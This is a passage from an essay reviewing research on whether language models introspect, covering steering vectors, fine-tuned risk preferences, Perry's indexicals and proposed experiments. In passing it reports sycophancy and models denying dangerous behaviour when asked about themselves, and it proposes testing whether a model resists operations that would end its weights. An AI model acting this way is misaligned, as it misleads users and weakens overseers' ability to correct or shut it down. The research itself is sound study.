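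By this standard, the risk experiments are closer to naming. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* supports the distinction. In Gemma 3 27B, detecting an injection and identifying the concept relied on largely different mechanisms, and according to the paper, a model can identify a concept simply by reading out the injected vector. So evidence that models sometimes detect injections does little to explain why a risk-trained model calls itself risky.

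Even noticing may have a simpler explanation. An injected concept might make a model say that it detects something so that it can go on to mention the concept. A commenter on *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* compared this to a playwright who has bet that he can work the word "aardvark" into a scene about brain stimulation. When a scientist in the play asks a patient whether she feels anything, the playwright has her say yes so that she can then say she sees an aardvark. To remove this incentive, Lindsey told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The detection rate was 18%, about the same as before. The commenter thought this was decent evidence for Lindsey's view but still wanted more experiments. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that open models continued to detect injections even when the prompt penalized them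 for mentioning any concept.

### Can choices and descriptions come apart?

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether one internal change affects both choices and self-reports. They used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and did not fine-tune them. They measured behavior with two games in which a player can keep flipping cards or pumping up a balloon for a growing reward, at a growing risk of losing it. They measured self-reports with a personality questionnaire and a questionnaire about risky activities.

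They built steering vectors in several ways. Some came from instructions to take or avoid risks in a game, some from the difference between situations in which the model itself chose more or less risk, and some from descriptions of a risk-taking person or of a broader personality. The effects below are medians, measured in standard deviations of the effects of random vectors. The researchers counted only effects above 3.5:

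| Source of the vector | Effect on choices | Effect on self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors changed the kind of output they were built from, either choices or descriptions, but only the instructions reliably affected both. Much of the instructions' effect on choices came from cues such as a preference for larger quantities. After the researchers removed these cues and other shortcuts, 32% of the effect on choices remained.

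They then combined a vector that changes choices with one that changes self-reports. When the two pushed in opposite directions, the models took more risks while describing themselves as more cautious, or the reverse, in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. One vector can therefore contain separate parts for behavior and description, a possibility that the experiments on fine-tuned models left open.

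This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who trained a vector only on choices and found that it also changed self-descriptions. But their training questions covered many situations, so a general concept of risk would have helped with all of them. Kocielnik and colleagues' choice-based vectors came from a single game and kept only 7% of their effect in the other game. They may encode something like "flip more cards". If so, the model's unchanged answers about risky activities aren't wrong. Kocielnik and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning may strengthen a link between behavior and self-report that is weak in the original model.

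Atkinson and colleagues looked for such a link in fine-tuned models. They trained small adapters, each on the preferences of one fictional character, and compared 32 that led to accurate reports with 32 that did not. In the models with accurate reports, the adapter influenced both choices and reports most at layer 38. In the others, it also influenced reports most at layer 38, but it influenced choices most at layer 49.

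The researchers then switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other task. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than models that reported inaccurately to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is good evidence that accurate reports tend to depend on the same learned changes as the model's choices. But some accurate models showed little overlap between the two tasks, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these may be "correct confabulators", which reach the right answer through an unrelated mechanism. If so, each explanation may be correct for some models.

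### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The missing experiment would start with a model that has learned to take risks and describes itself as risk-taking, then change its behavior without directly changing its self-description. Further training isn't precise enough, because it could alter the behavior and the stored description separately. This also makes it hard to interpret the finding that harmful models rated themselves as less harmful after retraining. Adding a vector for caution wouldn't work either, because it would make the word "cautious" more likely whether or not the self-description depended on the model's internal state.

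The vectors that Kocielnik and colleagues built from choices are better suited because they strongly affect choices but barely affect self-reports in models without the fine-tuning. An experimenter could build such a vector from the fine-tuned model's choices across many kinds of gambles, then subtract it both when the model chooses and when it describes itself. If the model then chose safe options and also called itself cautious, that would suggest its self-report depends on the state that drives its choices, provided the same subtraction had little effect on the original model's self-reports. If it chose safe options but still called itself risk-seeking, that would suggest the description is stored separately.

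The second result would be conclusive only if the subtraction affected the preference itself. A gambler whose friend stops her from placing a bet still likes gambling, and she is right to say so. Similarly, a change in the last few layers might block a risky answer without changing the preference behind it. The experimenter would therefore have to repeat the test at different layers, including the one where the fine-tuning first pushes the model toward risk.

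## Is this knowledge about oneself or about a described system?

Suppose such an experiment showed that a model's description of itself as risk-seeking depends on the state that drives its choices. The model would then have accurate information about a system, and that information would come from the system itself. But the model might still not know that it is that system. A person can likewise know a lot about someone without realizing that she is that person. Two philosophy papers from 1979 explain what she is missing, and their explanation is clear enough to apply to the experiments.

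### The shopper with the torn sack

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry describes following a trail of spilled sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell them about the mess. The trail got thicker with each lap, until he realized that the sack was in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and this belief was true and about him. But he stopped to fix the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

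No other way of referring to him could replace the "I". Believing that John Perry was making a mess would have given him a reason to stop only if he also believed that he was John Perry. A shopper with amnesia could hear his own name over the loudspeaker and keep walking because he didn't know it was his.

In a variation on the story, there are mirrors at both ends of the aisle. The shopper sees his own reflection with a leaking sack, takes it for another man on the other side of the counter and says, truly, "He is making a mess." His belief is about himself, and he got it by looking at himself, but he would still speed up to catch the man.

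In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know this, but neither knows which of the two he is. They have no facts about the world left to learn, so Lewis concludes that they lack a different kind of knowledge, which consists in ascribing a property to oneself.

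A fine-tuned model that outputs "I prefer risky options" could be like the shopper before or after his discovery. It may have information about a system that takes gambles and use the first person only because chatbots normally do. Or it may represent that information as being about itself. We can't tell which from the word "I", since the model outputs it in both cases. In the supermarket, we could tell from what the shopper did next.

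There are four arguments that the models in the experiments are still like the shopper before his discovery.

### A second model would give the same report

One argument starts from the definition of introspection that Binder and colleagues use. It has two premises:

- A model's report is introspective only if a stronger second model, given the same training data and the same question, would not make it.
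- A second model fine-tuned on the same gambles would also become risk-seeking and describe itself that way.

If both premises are true, the risk-trained model's report is not introspective. The second premise is well supported, because researchers have trained GPT-4o and two Gemma models on such choices, and all three then described themselves as risk-takers. Binder and colleagues could accept this conclusion, since they don't count knowledge of facts implied by the training data as introspection.

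The argument counts against privileged access, but people can have first-person knowledge of things that everyone else can find out in the same way. The patient in the example by Song and colleagues reads a thermometer and learns that he himself has a fever. He has no better access to this fact than anyone else in the room, but he knows it of himself and can act on it by staying in bed.

The second model is also an odd outsider, because when it outputs "I am risk-seeking", the report is about itself, and its training has made the report true. Perry makes a similar point about shoppers. Everyone who thinks "I am making a mess" is in the same state of mind, which leads each of them to check their cart, but they believe different things because each belief is about a different person. Similarly, two people who take the same sleeping pill will both say that they are drowsy without having learned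 anything about each other.

One better outsider would be a model that is given the list of gambles in its prompt, so it has the data without the disposition. It could probably work out that the first model tends to choose risky options, so the first model's report would still fail the test. But that failure wouldn't tell us whether the first model treats this fact as being about itself.

### Disguised cities and nameless functions

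The same kind of training also teaches models to describe things unrelated to themselves. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 distances and directions between known cities and five disguised ones, such as "City 50337". Each known city was at least 2,000 kilometers from the disguised city it was paired with, and the researchers added noise to the distances, so no single example revealed much. Afterwards, the model could often identify City 50337 as Paris, place it in France and answer questions about its food.

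In another task, the researchers gave 19 mathematical functions random names and trained the model on their inputs and outputs. The model could then write definitions such as "x + 14", although it failed to learn some of the functions. It must have inferred these things during fine-tuning. When the researchers instead put up to 200 examples in the prompt and required an immediate answer, GPT-3.5 did worse on every task and essentially failed on the cities.

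The argument is that a model can learn to describe a city accurately from scattered training examples, though no self is involved. An accurate description of its own taste for risk is therefore no evidence that the model has learned something about itself as itself. Wang and colleagues strengthen this argument by finding that a single learned vector is enough to produce descriptions of cities, functions and the model's taste for risk.

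One of the tasks is especially close to the risk experiment because its examples never name the pattern to be learned. They contain only inputs and outputs, and for an input of −9 the output is sometimes −10 and sometimes −27. The researchers then ask the model to list all functions "that you could compute in this task", and the right answer is x − 1 and 3x. The model might have learned something about itself or about the task, and nothing in the training data favors either possibility. Similarly, a model trained on gambles might have learned "I prefer risk" or "the right answer to these questions is the risky one".

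Wang and colleagues also add the vector in different places. For a disguised city, they add it at the code name, which gives the model something like "City 12345 is London" and ties a property to a particular thing. Risk questions have no such name, so they add the vector at the last token before the answer, where it may push the next word toward risk regardless of whom the question is about. This would explain why, in their early write-up, the vector also worked on questions with "you" removed. If so, the training may not have taught the model a fact about any system, including itself.

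*Behavioral Self-Awareness and Induced Persona Shifts in Fine-Tuned GPT Models* (Cocola, 2025) found signs of such a general push. After GPT-4o learned to take risks in a variety of scenarios, it was also more likely to choose a high-risk career, conspiracy media and a busy outdoor festival, even though going to a festival involves little risk. When the training switched from risky to safe choices halfway through, the model's risky choices and these "edgier" answers rose and fell together.

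Cocola also trained models on plain lotteries with stated odds. These models learned their preferences too, but their self-descriptions were much noisier, and "optimistic" was the most common word whether they had learned to seek risk or avoid it. This small study suggests that a model may describe itself as bold because its training examples imply a bold character, and that having a preference for risk may not be enough to produce that description.

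Still, a shared mechanism doesn't determine what the knowledge is about. A woman who concludes that she is always late may use the same reasoning she would use about her brother, but she still learns something about herself. The city and function tasks show that a model can learn to give such descriptions when no self is involved. To find out whether the risk case involves a self, we would need to know whether the model ascribes the taste for risk to itself in particular.

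### Macbeth's preferences

The most detailed self-reports come from Plunkett and colleagues, whose models gave numerical weights for preferences they had learned only from choices. But the preferences belonged to characters, since the instructions told the model to make decisions "on behalf of different people or characters" and a typical question began with "Imagine you are Jason Bourne". A model that has learned what Bourne wants in a vacuum cleaner can use this knowledge both to choose for him and to describe his taste, so the reports may accurately describe fictional people rather than the model itself.

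This is even more plausible for characters that were not in the training data. Plunkett and colleagues attribute the model's choices for Jean Valjean to its beliefs about which cereal he would prefer. The model's report of how heavily it weighted sugar may just be one of those beliefs.

The researchers asked how heavily "you" weighted each attribute and checked the answers against the model's own decisions. A defender could fairly say that the model was knowingly describing its own behavior, like an actor who explains that she plays Macbeth as a man who hates noise. But the experiment can't distinguish that actor from someone who has read the play and never been on stage. It would help to ask the same model how heavily Macbeth weighs noise, without asking it to imagine being him or to make a decision. If its answers were just as accurate, the reports about "you" would be no evidence that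 it knows anything about its own decisions.

The experiments on risk and insecure code avoid this problem because they don't use characters. But the assistant that answers the questions might itself be a character, and the shift in GPT-4o's tastes in careers and media makes this a serious possibility.

### What does "you" refer to?

Binder and colleagues' cross-trained models learned to answer questions about "you" with facts about another model, so a self-trained model's correct answers don't show that it takes "you" to mean itself. The word "you" also seems to matter little, since accuracy hardly changed when the researchers asked about "another model" instead.

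For some behavior, another model can predict what a model will do at least as well as the model itself can. Binder and colleagues also trained Llama and GPT-4o to predict Llama's sycophancy, such as whether Llama would switch its answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, against a baseline of 50%.

*Missing the Subject*, a philosophy paper on introspection in language models, argues that someone who is genuinely introspecting can't be confused about whose states they are reporting. A person may be wrong about whether she is hungry, but if she feels hungry, she can't sensibly wonder whose hunger it is. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. The paper argues that models' self-reports lack this immunity because they rest on information that would support the same judgment about another system. Its main example is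 a model that judges its sampling temperature from the style of a text that another model could have written.

GPT-4o's training on Llama's answers is perhaps a better example, because it taught the model to state facts about Llama as facts about "you". But a model trained on its own answers also has a source of information that rules out this mistake. If it computes "Fuji" in its own layers, the result must be its own answer, because it can't accidentally run Llama's weights. The process resembles hunger in this respect, even if the model never represents whose answer it is.

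GPT-4o seems to have kept using this source after the training, since its predictions matched its own behavior more often than they matched Llama's. The researchers had to score these answers as errors, though many were literally correct because the question was about "you".

*Missing the Subject* also argues that a language model has no lasting subject that could introspect. Each step of a conversation is a separate event, possibly in a different data center, and only the text connects the steps. This argument matters little for self-prediction, which happens in a single pass, but more for dispositions, which show up only across many conversations.

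It isn't obvious what "I" would refer to in that case. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) lists several candidates, including the model's weights, the running instance, its stable preferences and its lineage (the series of models it belongs to). The choice affects how we should interpret a model's reports about itself. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behavior, the training changed that behavior, and the models then partly described how they had behaved before. Those descriptions are about a different system if "I" refers to the current weights, but they are outdated self-descriptions if it refers to the lineage.

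*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) doubts that a language model's "I" refers to the model at all. When researchers asked a version of OLMo to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25 cases, with river walks and birdsong. The paper accepts that the model was imitating human diaries and concludes that context determines what "I" refers to. Asking for a diary entry is close to asking for fiction, so this is weak evidence about how models handle plainer questions. But the paper also suggests a reasonable standard: a system with a model of itself should know which descriptions are its own and be able to correct contradictions between them.

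### Is it enough to keep up with changes?

Some results count against the view that models only store descriptions of themselves. When further fine-tuning changed GPT-4o's answers, its predictions of those answers tended to change too. The steering experiments on risk also suggest that a report and the behavior it describes can draw on the same internal state. An outsider's notes on the model would not update when its behavior changed, or draw on its internal state.

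But this isn't enough for first-person knowledge, as the supermarket mirrors show. If the sack tore further, the shopper would see it in the mirror and update his belief at once. His information comes from himself, but he still doesn't know that he is the one making the mess. Similarly, GPT-4o's updated predictions are evidence that its information comes from the right system, but not that it takes the information to be about itself.

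When the shopper understood that he was the one making a mess, his belief changed what he did. Perry thinks this is why it is useful to group everyone who would say "I am making a mess". They believe different things, but we can expect all of them to look into their own carts. A model would meet a similar standard if it used a fact about itself to decide what to do. Most of the experiments don't test this. *Introspection in LLMs*, a proposal posted online, points out that in both self-prediction and fine-tuning studies, "using" an introspective state means little more than reporting it.

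Using information about oneself isn't enough either. *Missing the Subject* objects that many systems regulate themselves without introspecting. For example, a laptop slows down when its processor overheats, but nobody thinks it knows it is hot. A stricter criterion would require the same information to affect both what a model reports about itself and what it does, without anyone telling the model that it is the system in question.

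One could go further and require the model to have a concept of itself. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, thinks that our basic perceptions don't involve such a concept. When a waiter puts a full mug of beer in front of him, he sees it, learns that he has a beer in front of him and reaches for it. He doesn't need an inner word for himself, because what he sees is always in front of him and the arm he moves is always his own. If he is right, a model wouldn't need an internal "I" either. It would need a source of information that is always about that model and leads to suitable actions without a further premise about which system the model is.

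### A game about whose message it is

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reports a test of this kind about who wrote a message, a much simpler fact than a disposition. Chatbot software labels each message as coming from the user, the assistant (the model's own role) or the system instructions. The researchers put the same text under each label. In 13 of 25 open models, the hidden states clearly distinguished the assistant's message from the other two. Seven of these 13 could also identify their own messages when asked, while none of the other 12 could. This pattern would arise by chance with a probability of 0.004.

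The researchers also designed a game that never asks the model who wrote a message. The instructions explain the rules for guessing a number, and then a message follows in which the writer declares that they will set the number. The model should reply "Go ahead" if the message has the assistant's label, and guess if it has the user's. The model therefore has to work out its role from who wrote the message, and then act on that role.

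EXAONE-4.0.1-32B and a small MiMo model could identify their own messages when asked, but they did not distinguish the two situations in the game. Testing only their reports would not have revealed this difference between what they could report and how they acted.

The researchers also edited the hidden states of six of the seven models that could identify their own messages, including these two. One edit replaced a few values in each layer of the assistant's message with those for the same text from a user, and the models then almost never claimed the message as their own. The other edit gave a user's message the assistant's values, which made the models more likely to claim it. The researchers then repeated the game with these edits. In every combination of model and instructions that had passed their checks, at least one of the two edits changed the model's role as predicted, and neither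 changed it in the wrong direction. The same internal signal therefore influences both the report and the action.

But the signal marks the assistant's turns in the conversation, and the model may not have written the text in them. Text written by someone else would count as the model's own if it carried the assistant's label.

A skeptic could also object that a person reading the transcript would do equally well. Asked to write the assistant's next line, she would see that the assistant had set the number and write "Go ahead", without believing that she was the assistant. The model might likewise be continuing a script about someone else. However, the reader can stop and do something else, while everything the model outputs becomes the assistant's next message. It is hard to see what the model would gain by also representing "I am the assistant", and on Perry's view it wouldn't have to.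 This seems to be a minimal case of first-person knowledge, although it is about a role in a conversation and not a disposition.

### Changing the subject of the question

For dispositions, the simplest test is to ask the same question about "you", about a named model and about AI assistants in general. Blandfort and Pawar did this for models' ordinary tendencies and found that answers about "you" predicted a model's behavior no better than answers about AI agents in general. In their evaluation of dangerous behavior, models consistently gave denials when asked first-person questions about any named model, while their answers about AI agents in general still varied with the situation. This suggests that the denials come from the first-person wording and not from anything a model knows about itself.

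The test would be more informative for a disposition that comes from fine-tuning, because researchers would know what is new about the model. They could ask a GPT-4o trained on gambles to rate its own risk tolerance and that of the ordinary GPT-4o, Claude and a typical user. If all four ratings rose, the training would have made the model more likely to call anyone risk-seeking. If only its rating of itself rose, the model would be attributing the disposition specifically to itself and distinguishing itself from the GPT-4o it may have read about in its training text.

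### Two copies with opposite dispositions

Another test would use two copies of a model, one trained to take risks and the other to avoid them. The experimenter would then train each copy on descriptions of the other, worded as if they were about "you", but only for decisions about money. The risk-taking copy would learn to say that it prefers a sure thing. The experimenter would then ask it to describe itself on other topics, such as travel, where it still takes risks. If it called itself cautious there too, its self-description would reflect whatever the training associated with "you". If it called itself risk-seeking, it would probably be drawing on its own disposition. Binder and colleagues did similar cross-training, but on answers to single prompts, and GPT-4o often kept answering as itself.

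Even if the gambler described itself correctly, this would only show where its information comes from. The example of the two gods suggests a test of whether a copy knows which system it is. Both copies read the same documents about two assistants, Alder, which likes to gamble, and Birch, which doesn't. Nothing in the documents identifies the reader as either one. The experimenter asks each copy whether it is Alder or Birch. If each consistently picks the right name, its own disposition must have made the difference, because both read the same documents.

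A copy that tends to gamble might pass this test by giving the name it associates with gambling in response to any question. The experimenter should therefore also ask it which of the two assistants is the better cook, or ask it to pick one of the two names at random. If the copy answers "Alder" every time, it hasn't identified itself.

### Acting on a self-description

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* asks whether a model's idea of itself affects what it does. The plan is to train a model to identify with something specific, such as its weights or the running instance, then test whether it resists operations that would end that thing while its attitude to its other attributes stays largely the same. If both hold, the self-description guides the model's behavior. But the training would have supplied that description, so the model could act on it without having learned anything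 from its own states.

A test of whether a model knows its learned disposition would have to make the model work out which kind of system it is. The possible answers also must not appeal to the disposition, or the model could answer correctly just by doing what it was trained to do. For example, an experimenter could tell the model that assistants that like to gamble should reply with a green circle and assistants that prefer sure things should reply with a blue square. Neither symbol is riskier than the other, and the model isn't asked to describe itself. If a model trained to take risks replied with the green circle, it would be applying the rule to itself.

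The experimenter would have to swap the symbols in half the trials, in case the model prefers green. A correct reply could also come from a stored description. To check this, the experimenter could remove the internal state that drives the risky choices and see whether the model switches to the other symbol.
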